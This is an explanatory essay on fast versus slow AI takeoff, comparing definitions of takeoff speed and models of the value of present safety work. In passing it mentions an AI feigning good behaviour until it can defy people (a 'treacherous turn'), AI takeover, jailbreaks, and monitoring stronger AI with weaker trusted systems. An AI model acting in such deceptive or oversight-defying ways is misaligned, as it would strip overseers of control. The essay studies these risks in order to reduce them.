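# Fast and slow AI takeoff: how speed affects foresight, public attention and the value of work done now

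## What takeoff speed and leverage mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems that far exceed people in almost every field. Some researchers expect it to take days or months, others years or decades. Its length affects how much warning governments and the public get, and how well people working on AI safety (preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI) understand the danger while they can still act.

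Suppose an engineer has one year of work to give to AI safety and cannot know how fast takeoff will be. She could work on safeguards for a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, when whatever exists on the first day is probably all that anyone will have. Or she could prepare for a takeoff of ten years or more by helping to build a research group or a body of law that would be useful only later. To choose sensibly, she needs to know what "fast" means, and writers on the subject use the word in several different ways. She also needs to be able to explain why a year of work might be worth more in one case than in the other.

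### Takeoff speed and AI timelines

Takeoff speed is how quickly things change around and after the arrival of human-level AI. People often confuse it with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster can expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by twenty years of further progress, or nothing until 2060 and then a change that is over in a month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, treats the speed of capability gain as a separate disagreement from whether current methods can reach human level and how quickly the economy would absorb the result. The report also shows that a forecast date can depend heavily on how the event is defined. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task,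 but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

When advanced AI arrives and how fast takeoff goes are separate quantities, but they probably go together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons why a later arrival should mean a slower takeoff. The first is that an intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI improves AI, could run on different feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips, and these loops run at very different speeds. If software alone is enough to set off the explosion, it comes early and runs fast, but if it has to wait for AI that can also run factories, it comes later and is limited by how fast factories can produce. The second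 reason is that if each further gain in intelligence is hard to get, that difficulty both delays human-level AI and slows progress beyond it.

OpenAI has planned around the opposite pairing, in which human-level AI comes soon and then improves gradually. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for this strategy. It argues partly that an early arrival leaves less time for a "compute overhang" to build up, meaning a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use on a new kind of system. But if human-level AI came early, developers would also have far less hardware than they could buy, which leaves plenty of room for a sudden jump in scale. Forethought's second reason seems stronger, since it does not depend on guesses about the chip market.

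The engineer who prepares for a fast takeoff is therefore also preparing, to some extent, for an early one. Her year of work has to produce something usable soon.

### Three definitions that can disagree

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff by the clock, from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his bands: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the bands stands a small model:

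rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise sharply around human level, first because success attracts money and then because the AI starts to contribute. After a point he calls crossover, the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself, and each gain speeds up the next.

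The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary technology is from crossover. Suppose Google's staff spend half a percent of their working hours on web searches, and the company makes search 10% faster. This saves 0.05% of staff time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner, but growth does not become explosive. Bostrom still thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely for AI. According to the guide, the most controversial step in his argument is the claim that heavy investment once AI is around human level would either bring crossover soon or produce explosive growth without it.

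Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in August 2014, measure takeoff speed in a similar way but use different cutoffs. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Bostrom would classify both a three-month and a five-year takeoff as moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. They also let takeoff end at either of two points, when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work.

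In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require judging what counts as human-level AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at a more familiar 3% it takes more than twenty years. World output has never doubled in four years, so the test does not yet give a result. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the test alongside Bostrom's bands and says the usual criteria for a takeoff are ambiguous.

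The word "slow" misleads many newcomers here. Christiano's point is that in a slow takeoff AI has *larger* effects on the world, *sooner*. Imagine two worlds that both reach superintelligence in 2040. In the fast one, life in 2037 looks much like life today. In the slow one, weaker AI has by 2037 already remade whole industries and armies, and the final systems appear in a world that is changing at a frantic pace. ("Sooner" depends on holding the 2040 date fixed. Someone who believes in slow takeoff may also put superintelligence later, and then the upheaval need not come any earlier counted from now.)

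The three definitions can give three different answers for the same forecast if takeoff is measured from the point when AI can do every job. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses one such forecast, from a model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People had called this kind of scenario "slow takeoff", a label Davidson considers a misnomer.

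| Definition | What it measures in Davidson's forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Less than a year from human-level to superhuman AI | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | The same stretch | Fast |
| Christiano | Growth of world output before its first one-year doubling | Slow if employers adopt AI as soon as it can do the work, fast if they lag |

Even the second row is uncertain, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord start counting from "near human-level" AI. A reader who thinks AI that can do half of all jobs is already near human level would count more than a year and might well call the same history slow.

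The verdict in the last row depends on what people do with the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, describes an AI sector that improves steadily for years but remains a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative, so output jumps even though the technology advances slowly. A reply to the post gives a numerical example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces one unit, because total output then grows from two units to four over the next year. Four years before that point, AI produced almost nothing and the total was about one unit, so with a little ordinary growth a four-year doubling has already happened, which makes this a slow takeoff.

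If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test. The first one-year doubling of world output then begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI has added about 12% to world output, far short of a doubling. So an economist and an engineer could watch the same machines improve and disagree about how fast the takeoff is without either being wrong.

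*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on a model like Davidson's, usefully distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. Bostrom's definition measures capabilities, Christiano's measures impact, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two endpoints allow for either.

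From here on, "fast takeoff" means one that lasts days to months, or that begins before weaker AI has changed the economy. "Slow takeoff" means one that lasts years or decades, in which weaker AI transforms the world first. Some scenarios, including versions of Davidson's, partly fit both definitions, so calling them just "fast" or "slow" is not very useful.

### Leverage

How likely each kind of takeoff is does not settle where the engineer should put her year. She also has to ask how much good the year would do if a given kind of takeoff came true. Forethought calls this quantity leverage and keeps it apart from probability:

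value of preparing for a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario

For example, a researcher deciding how to spend a year might think a slow takeoff is three times as likely as a fast one. She should still prepare for a fast takeoff if her work would do more than three times as much good in that case. If it would do less than that, she should prepare for a slow one. People who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about what to do, because they differ on how much good the work would do in each case. Much of the debate over takeoff speed is this kind of disagreement.

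Forethought splits the leverage of work against AI takeover (AI systems seizing control) into two factors: how much the work lowers the chance of takeover, and how good the future would be if no takeover happened. If the world avoids takeover, the engineer's year of work achieves less when a dictator then takes power than when the world governs itself well.

Two further ideas help estimate how much risk a year of work could remove. The first is neglectedness, which is how little work others would do on a scenario by default. It matters because the tenth person on a problem usually finds easier gains than the ten-thousandth. Neglectedness depends on everyone who will work on the problem before the outcome is settled, including people who have not started yet. Today's researchers are the same people whichever takeoff is coming, so counting only them cannot show which scenario is more neglected.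 The scenarios differ in how many people would join later, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord base their argument for working on fast takeoffs on how few people would have time to join.

Affectability is how much work done now can change the outcome of a scenario. It can be low even when a scenario is extremely neglected. For example, almost nobody is preparing for a takeoff that begins in secret next month and finishes by spring, but a project that needs a year to produce anything would not help. Affectability is also lower in scenarios that would go well anyway, because there is little risk to remove. Forethought makes a similar point about longer timelines, where it expects both lower risk and more people working to reduce it. Anyone arguing that a scenario is neglected therefore also needs to explain what people could do about it.

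### Foreseeability, salience and the clear-sighted period

How many others join in, and how well they direct their work, depends partly on what people can foresee. A takeoff is foreseeable if nobody creates an AI with a transformative capability while most actors, weighted by influence, think that capability very unlikely to appear within a year. This definition comes from a reply to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2020 that humanity could lose its power to change the outcome before economic growth picks up at all.

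Actors pass the test if they regard the capability as a real possibility, even if they have made no plans for it. But it is not enough for a few well-informed specialists to see this possibility if ministers and company heads have stopped listening to them.

Foreseeability also differs from speed. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes in its textbook between how fast AI improves and whether it improves smoothly and predictably or in sudden jumps. A fast takeoff can be smooth, so someone who trusts the trend can foresee it, though perhaps not far in advance.

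Salience is how visible and important AI's effects and dangers seem to people outside the field. It can be high when foreseeability is low, or low when foreseeability is high. Suppose a company builds a system that can replace its entire research staff. Its executives, its rivals and the responsible officials might have foreseen this because they had watched internal measurements climb toward that point for two years. If the public had seen only a slightly better chatbot in that time, the capability would have had almost no salience. Now suppose instead that layoffs and AI-driven fraud have made AI the main issue of an election, so salience is very high, but the company's own research director and the officials still expect such a system to take a decade. Then a change in design produces one within a few months.

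Neither of these shows whether people will have time to act on what they see. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "nearsightedness" for the problem that specific safety work done early may turn out to be useless, because nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take. They expect a slow takeoff to include a later period when researchers know much better what they face. This is called the "clear-sighted period" here, which is not an established term. It begins when people know the form of the danger and ends at the point of no return, after which they can no longer change the outcome.

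```
   form of danger    |   form of danger known,  |   outcome
   still unknown     |   action still works     |   out of reach
 --------------------|--------------------------|------------------> time
                     |   CLEAR-SIGHTED PERIOD   |
                     ^                          ^
              form becomes clear        point of no return
```

The middle interval can be shorter than the takeoff. If AI remade the economy over ten years, but dangerous systems appeared only in the last few months, the takeoff would be slow, but people would see the danger clearly for only a short time. There could also be no middle interval, if people understood the danger only after they could no longer stop it.

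How useful the clear-sighted period is also depends on the kind of work. CeSIA's textbook gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Today developers find a jailbreak and fix it in the next version of the model. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every such weakness before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely. Governments act more slowly than software developers, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. If the clear-sighted period lasts two years, a company that can retrain a model in a month can make many attempts, but a legislature that needs three years to pass and enforce a law would have to start earlier, while the form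 of the danger is still a guess.

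## The case for working on fast takeoffs because few others would be ready

If the clear-sighted period is very short, few people will have time to join the work before it ends. Cotton-Barratt and Ord took this as a reason to aim today's safety research at fast takeoffs. Much of their essay explains why a slow takeoff would be better, and their case for preparing for a fast one follows from the same reasons.

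### Why a slow takeoff looks better

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the clear-sighted period in a slow takeoff could make researchers' work "several times more valuable".

The essay gives more weight to how far concern would spread. Once people see advanced AI as imminent, support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of work could grow to perhaps hundreds of times what researchers had done before. The drawback of late work is that some research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the result of the last, so a thousand people who join in the final year cannot do ten years of it. The essay argues that the amount of extra work would probably outweigh this, and that a slower takeoff leaves more time for sequential work anyway. The figure of "hundreds" is a guess without data behind it, and the rest of the argument depends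 heavily on it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's remaining reason is about power. A company that developed human-level AI commercially would probably license copies for many uses, and in a slow takeoff its rivals would have time to catch up. Many actors would then hold advanced AI (a "multipolar outcome"). Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this would keep the balance of power closer to today's for a while, leaving more time for safety work, though they don't claim it is good overall. It would also make the world less dependent on any one system, which matters if an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to defy people (a "treacherous turn"). A comment under their essay counters that several powers with advanced AI might fall into an arms race that a quick monopoly would avoid.

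It follows that people should generally push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence its speed, but should generally aim today's safety research at a fast one, because far less work would otherwise go into it. An engineer who spends her year on a slow takeoff may be adding to a body of work that others will expand a hundredfold anyway.

### How much more a year of work adds

The claim that extra work counts for more where there is less of it needs a number. One way to get it is in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay from a series by Cotton-Barratt on setting research priorities. It treats a problem as having a hidden threshold: the problem is solved once total work reaches that amount, and no earlier. For problems like fusion power or making AI safe, people may not know the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. The essay therefore suggests treating every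 doubling of effort as equally likely to reach it, within some plausible range. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, then:

chance of success with total work *z* = ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*)

Suppose the engineer thinks AI safety needs between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years of work but has no idea where in that range the answer lies. The range covers five tenfold steps, so each step has a one-in-five chance of containing the amount needed. Suppose also that people would do 1,000 researcher-years of work before a fast takeoff ends and 100,000 before a slow one ends. A team of ten now works for one extra year.

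| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years by default | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that they solve the problem | 40% | 80% |
| Increase in total work from the team's year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Increase in the logarithm of total work | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| Increase in the chance of success | about 0.09 percentage points | about 0.0009 percentage points |

The team does a hundred times as much good in the fast takeoff, although the slow one is twice as likely to go well. This ratio does not depend on the range the engineer chose, because the gain from one more unit of work is 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y* ÷ *x*)), and if the range is the same in both cases, only the total *z* differs. The gain is also proportional to 1 ÷ *z* in another of the essay's models, a Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail of very hard cases.

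The gap is even wider if most of the work in the slow takeoff happens after researchers know what the threat is. If that knowledge makes their work three times as valuable, the 100,000 researcher-years in the slow takeoff are worth nearly 300,000 of today's, and the engineer's year matters even less there than the table suggests.

However, the table rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that takeoff starts soon. If it were twenty years away and 1,000 people did ordinary research until then, both totals would rise by 20,000 researcher-years, to 21,000 and 120,000. The hundredfold gap would shrink to less than sixfold, so fast takeoffs are extremely neglected only if they also come early.

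The other assumption is that the team's work brings nobody else in. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tested how much this matters in a similar case, comparing safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years with safety work for AI that arrives twenty to seventy years from now. The comparison is about timelines rather than takeoff speed, but the reasoning about neglect is the same. He asked a handful of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and the total work on the late problem was ten times as large. Multiplying these figures makes a unit of work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as a unit of work on late AI.

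Cotton-Barratt then built a second model in which work attracts more work. It assumes that a 1% increase in effort today leads to 1% more effort at every later date, so a long wait no longer dilutes the increase. In this model, work on the late problem was about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models.

The individual estimates also varied widely, with the five answers for total work ranging from 1.4 to 30 times as much on the late problem. With the other medians held fixed, that range moves the first model's result from just under 0.5 to about 10, which is enough to reverse the advice. None of the five answers came near the "hundreds of times" in the 2014 essay, though they were to a different question. So the neglect argument clearly favours working on fast takeoffs, but by a very uncertain amount that depends mostly on how many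 people would join later.

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay made a similar point about slow takeoffs. The commenter thought that people who start early could shape how society approaches a slow takeoff, and that this advantage might outweigh the case for working on fast takeoffs because they are neglected. The commenter also said fast takeoffs seemed too unlikely to be the main focus. The reply was that the answer depends on both leverage and likelihood. That is right, but the table leaves out the advantage of starting early, since a person who founds a field has more effect than the ten-thousandth person to join it.

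### Why strategy needs a different assumption

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people doing technical safety work may reasonably plan as if takeoff will be fast, because their early work matters most in that case. They call it a mistake to plan this way when choosing a strategic direction, since that choice can change how likely a fast takeoff is.

The numbers in the table show why. Suppose the engineer gives a fast takeoff a 25% chance. The overall chance of success is then 25% × 40% + 75% × 80%, or 70%. If a policy cuts the chance of a fast takeoff to 24%, the overall chance of success rises to 70.4%. Getting the same improvement from research on fast takeoffs would take about 200 extra researcher-years. But if the engineer had assumed a fast takeoff, she would have scored the policy at zero, because she would have treated the probability of a fast takeoff as fixed at 100%.

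Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of brain-like, or "neuromorphic", AI. Such a system would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clean internal structure. That would be bad in a fast takeoff, and people concerned with safety had argued against the approach for this reason. But an opaque system might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because they think a slow takeoff looks much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people should perhaps *prefer* brain-like designs.

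That "perhaps" is important. Suppose a brain-like design lowers the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 40% to 30%, but also cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 25% to 10%. If the chance of success in a slow takeoff stays at 80%, the overall chance of success rises from 70% to 75%. But opacity would surely do some harm in a slow takeoff too. If it lowers success there to 74%, the overall chance falls to 69.6%, slightly below the original 70%. The design therefore helps only if its effect on speed is large. The commenter who doubted fast takeoffs also preferred brain-like AI, arguing that it would be safer partly because people already understand how humans work and because it would be more likely to have human-like values.

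Research on fast takeoffs can change how likely they are. Much of it deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this focus makes sense as a hedge, but they warn that it could backfire if drawing attention to the power of self-improvement encourages developers to build self-improving systems. This could affect what the engineer publishes. A method for detecting when a system is redesigning itself may be safe to share, while a detailed account of how to build such a system probably isn't, even if both came from research on the same danger.

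### When a little work may be as good as none

The neglect argument can also fail if success depends on reaching a threshold of work. Suppose everyone knew that AI safety needed exactly 10,000 researcher-years. A fast takeoff with 1,000 would still fail with the team's extra ten, and a slow takeoff with 100,000 would succeed without them. The hundredfold advantage of working on the fast takeoff would therefore disappear. The extra work would help most in a takeoff of middling length that was heading for just under 10,000.

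In February 2017, a reader raised a version of this problem in a comment on the forum copy of *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014). The reader linked to a curve and asked whether the advice depended on where each kind of takeoff would fall on it, and therefore on how optimistic or pessimistic one is about making AI safe. The reply was that this calls for an adjustment, but probably a modest one. None of the existing arguments about the difficulty of the problem seemed very robust, so it made sense to spread one's guesses widely. And when nobody knows where the threshold is, each extra year of work has some small chance of reaching it, so the curve becomes a gentle slope instead of a sharp step.

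According to the same reply, the reader's curve was plausible if its horizontal axis measured work on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the total. The scale decides the question, because on a logarithmic scale the value of an extra year of work depends partly on its share of the total. With totals of 1,000 for a fast takeoff and 100,000 for a slow one, that share is a hundred times larger in the fast takeoff. If a doubling of work added only 1 percentage point to the chance of success in a fast takeoff, because the field was still far from any likely threshold, and 10 points in a slow takeoff, where the curve was steep, an extra year would still do about ten times as much good in the fast takeoff. The slow takeoff would come out ahead only if a doubling were worth more than a hundred times as much in it. The reply added that to believe in a curve that sharp, a person would need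 to understand the problem very well and be justifiably confident in that understanding.

This answer works well for research whose difficulty is unknown, but less well when people know that part of the job needs a minimum amount of work. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* allows for this case. If a project consists of an unpredictable part and a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work, it cannot succeed with less than 1,000 units, however easy the unpredictable part turns out to be.

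Safety work probably includes some parts whose difficulty is fairly predictable. Finding a reliable way to check an AI's goals might take a researcher a month, or it might never happen, but building the check into every large training system could take a fairly predictable 3,000 researcher-years. A fast takeoff that allowed only 1,000 researcher-years in total would then be hopeless. The essay also describes the opposite case, in which people know a slow and tedious method that would certainly work with 100,000 units of effort. Extra work would be very valuable in a slow takeoff that would otherwise fall slightly short of that amount. In both cases, knowing more about the difficulty favours working on the slow takeoff.

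### Neglected does not mean affectable

Even if the problem of thresholds can be solved, the logarithmic model includes only the amount of work people do. It assumes that someone will be able to use the results, and that assumption is the weakest part of the case for working on fast takeoffs.

A company might discover that its newest AI system is improving itself, with perhaps three weeks before the staff lose control of it. An engineer might have published a method for detecting hidden goals two years earlier, but it would help only if somebody at the company knew about it, trusted it and persuaded the people in charge to stop and use it. The method would also have to work on this system, which might look nothing like the ones the engineer tested. If it failed at first, there might be no time to repair it. In a slow takeoff, thousands of people in companies and governments would make decisions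 over many years, so a result they ignored or misapplied once could still influence a later decision.

The engineer helps only if every step succeeds, so the chances of each step multiply. If she gives a one-in-four chance that the company uses her method, a one-in-five chance that it suits the system, and a one-in-five chance that it works without repairs, her chance of helping is one in a hundred. That would cancel the hundredfold advantage if the same work were certain to be useful in a slow takeoff.

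Early work may address the wrong design. In a paper on when to do different kinds of safety work, Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and later learns that this was not the part of AI that mattered most. How this risk affects the neglect argument depends on whether other researchers make the same mistake.

Suppose nine out of ten projects turn out useless, but the failures are scattered because different researchers back different designs. Then only 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years in the fast takeoff are useful, and on average one of the team's ten. The team still adds 1% to the useful total, so its leverage is unchanged. Now suppose everyone studies the same kind of system, which has a one-in-ten chance of being the right kind. In nine cases out of ten, all the work is wasted, so the team's expected contribution falls tenfold. The objection is therefore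 strongest against the research that most people are already doing, and weaker against work on a plausible design that others have ignored.

Fast takeoffs also make some of the most promising safety methods less effective. Forethought thinks the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to constrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring their behaviour or helping with safety research. When these methods are less effective, there is more risk for safety work to address, but it is also harder to reduce.

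Slow takeoffs may still be hard to influence. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a 2017 essay by Tobias Baumann for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, describes obstacles in both cases. In a hard (fast) takeoff, people may quickly be "out of the loop". Laws, campaigns and negotiations then lose much of their effect, and the technical properties of the system matter more. If AI instead develops gradually and spreads through the economy, there is no single machine to control, and its technical development may be as hard to steer as industrialisation was.

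The comparison with industrialisation shows that people can have time to act without having much influence. An inventor in 1780 had decades to act, but it is hard to say what she could have done to change how the factory system developed. Baumann adds that people can mainly hope to shape the first kind of advanced AI directly, because what follows is so hard to predict or influence. If AI spreads through the economy first and a single powerful agent emerges from it later, today's technical work on that agent would have to remain useful through a transition led by systems far more capable than people.

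Work on institutions has a similar weakness. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post, warns that if the world changes a lot before superhuman AI arrives, today's efforts to change institutions or public policy could be irrelevant by then. So early work on the slow takeoff needs a discount too. If only one in ten early efforts would still matter after a decade of upheaval, the engineer's one-in-a-hundred chance in the fast takeoff leaves it with a tenfold advantage.

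Baumann agrees that a slow takeoff would draw more safety work from others. He expects that AI failures would do enough damage for customers or regulators to force companies to make their systems safe, and that safety might attract resources comparable to those for climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would have technical researchers concentrate on the fast takeoff. But Baumann leans towards expecting a slow one, so he asks how best to shape that, and he is mildly sceptical that the answer is technical work on controlling AI. If others will do that work anyway, he thinks policy work or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers might be more promising. He makes an exception for specific technical questions that would stay neglected even with much more money in the field. He makes another for the possibility that ordinary safety methods stop working once AI passes some level of capability,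 because a large industry might then do a great deal of safety work and still neglect the part that matters.

### Work that could still pay off

The objection is much weaker for work that is finished and in use before takeoff begins. If a leading company already runs a monitoring system on all its AI agents, nobody has to discover it in the last three weeks. A tested plan for restricting a dangerous model is worth more than a promising research programme, which would need years that a fast takeoff does not allow. Similarly, for early arrival dates, Forethought values detailed plans built on techniques that are ready to use now.

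Research on a specific design can also be useful, but only if AI turns out to resemble that design. Cotton-Barratt suggests that preparing for early AI may mean making assumptions about what the AI will be like, so that researchers solve at least some cases in full. If several small teams each assume a different plausible design, one of them might have something usable when AI arrives, whereas a general theory covering every design might still be unfinished.

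Baumann recommends building expertise and credibility in the AI community because they are useful whichever way AI develops. They also directly address the problem of adoption. An engineer whom a company's research director already trusts might get a warning heard in an afternoon, while a stranger with a better argument might not get a reply before the takeoff is over. Her influence helps little, though, if it is confined to a company that turns out not to be leading.

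Most of the objection also doesn't apply to efforts to slow takeoff, because people carry them out while they still have time to act. But nobody has shown how much a given policy would change the speed.

The value of slow-growing projects such as student outreach depends on when a fast takeoff begins. They are nearly useless if it begins next year, but today's students could be running the safety teams if it begins in 2045. Their work would have to be in place when the takeoff begins, and the field might by then be too large for the neglect argument to apply with much force.

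## The case that a slow takeoff makes later work better and changes what is worth doing now

Cotton-Barratt and Ord would leave most technical work on a slow takeoff to the larger and better-informed group of researchers who would join later. But people working now can improve that later work, for example by training the researchers who will do it or by starting projects that would not finish in time if they began later. The value of this early work depends on what kind of work it is and how much time is left.

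### When an hour of work is worth most

Also in 2014, Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, about when work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, does the most good. His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that it is hard to see far in advance which work will be useful. He also expects that better tools could make the same research easier later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

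Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Suppose a charity trains ten specialists a year in one kind of AI, and after ten years everyone can see that it was the wrong kind. Someone who works this out after two years can save eighty people from the wrong training, compared with only twenty after eight years. Ord calls this kind of work "course setting" and counts his own essay as an example.

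Ord makes a similar case for self-improvement, meaning lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has longer to use it. Organisations can improve themselves too, and he thinks it is particularly important to lower the chance that a young movement collapses.

Investing and recruiting are also better done early. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting may do much better, because recruits bring in further recruits. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This multiplying effect lasts only until the movement has reached most of the people likely to join. He also warned that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more fragile.

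Ord's last reason for starting early is that some research has to happen in sequence, which he calls "serial depth". He was least certain about this one, because the business examples he knew of seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

Overall, he thought it quite plausible that an hour spent on growth or course setting now could produce ten times as much value. If both of his factors of ten are measured against an ordinary hour of later research, an hour of recruiting today is worth a hundred hours of specific research today. Both factors are rough guesses, and he suggested that someone build quantitative models.

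Ord recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He especially favoured general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. He made an exception for early research that serves the same aims, such as a few good papers that might show whether a risk is credible or make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join.

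### The same advice with less time

Ord expected to have 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI arrived. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median for a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050.

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 essay on AI strategy, uses a much shorter period. It guesses that AI and wider human attention will increase the world's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. This milestone is different from human-level AI, but it shows how short some people now expect the period of mostly human work to be.

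The table shows what the shorter period does to Ord's reasons for investing early. The rates are illustrative, since he gives only loose ranges.

| How the engineer uses her year | 30 years left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Saves her salary at 3% a year above inflation | It buys 2.4 times as much work | It buys 1.2 times as much work |
| Recruits people, whose numbers then grow by 15% a year | They grow 66-fold | They double |
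| Trains, and works 20% faster afterwards | She gains 4.8 years of work | She loses 0.2 years of work |

A movement would probably stop growing long before it was 66 times its original size, but even a much smaller gain would justify recruiting first. With five years left, the gains from growth are small, and the year of training isn't worth the time it takes. Nearsightedness also matters less, because the systems that will exist in five years are easier to picture than those that will exist in thirty. Both changes favour direct work. In his essay, Ord similarly expected the best career advice to move over the decades from movement building towards specialist technical work.

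However, the engineer should count the years until the point of no return, which may come long after human-level AI. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2031. If takeoff then lasts three weeks, she has about five years and should use the right-hand column. If it lasts fifteen years and people can change the outcome for most of that time, she has well over ten years, and recruiting and training have time to produce results. Someone who expects human-level AI soon can still follow much of Ord's advice if she also expects a slow takeoff.

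Takeoff speed also affects how useful general-purpose resources are. A $10 million fund helps only once somebody spends it, and finding good people to hire can easily take longer than a three-week takeoff. In a slow takeoff, the fund's managers could wait until they understood the danger and still have years to spend the money.

In 2026 a forum curator highlighted Ord's essay again and asked whether people had divided their efforts well since it was written. One commenter tentatively thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times taken resources from projects that were helping it grow. This is only one person's impression, but it describes the mistake Ord wanted people to avoid.

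### Finding what industry will miss

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that what people who choose direct research should study depends heavily on takeoff speed, because speed determines who else will be working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend).

In a fast takeoff, he argued, the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the few people who already worry about it are responsible for most of the alignment research that happens. As in an ordinary research field, they want a technical problem solved, so they try to solve it.

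In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems too weak to do great damage. Companies then work on these problems because they want their products to behave as intended. Shlegeris compared the position of early researchers to a strange collaboration with future colleagues, who will greatly outnumber them and control the powerful systems, but may be too careless in some ways and fail to plan ahead in others. Early researchers should work on what these colleagues will neglect, which requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when.

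Shlegeris thought he had misjudged several well-known proposals for this reason. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer more easily. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) uses today's AI to help people supervise the next version. He came to think that developers would obviously use simple versions of all three. For example, a company that already uses its AI to answer questions would also use it to check the new AI's answers. He summed up this view as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal," which he called slightly exaggerated.

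On this view, the people who proposed these methods had mainly worked out the limits of what the methods could do. That work is still useful, because Shlegeris was not sure that companies would use the methods to their limits. A company might run one round of debate on each important answer because that takes little compute, but never find out whether ten rounds would catch a lie that one round misses. An engineer who spends a year building one-round debate saves the company a little time, but if she finds out when one round fails, she may change what the company does.

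A company might stop at the simple version partly because of cost. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Addison (2021) considered a case where safe AI costs 10% more to build. He thought a few small companies might accept this, but a trillion-dollar company would need a lot of public pressure to do so. Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, because a slow takeoff leaves time for small accidents to frighten customers and regulators.

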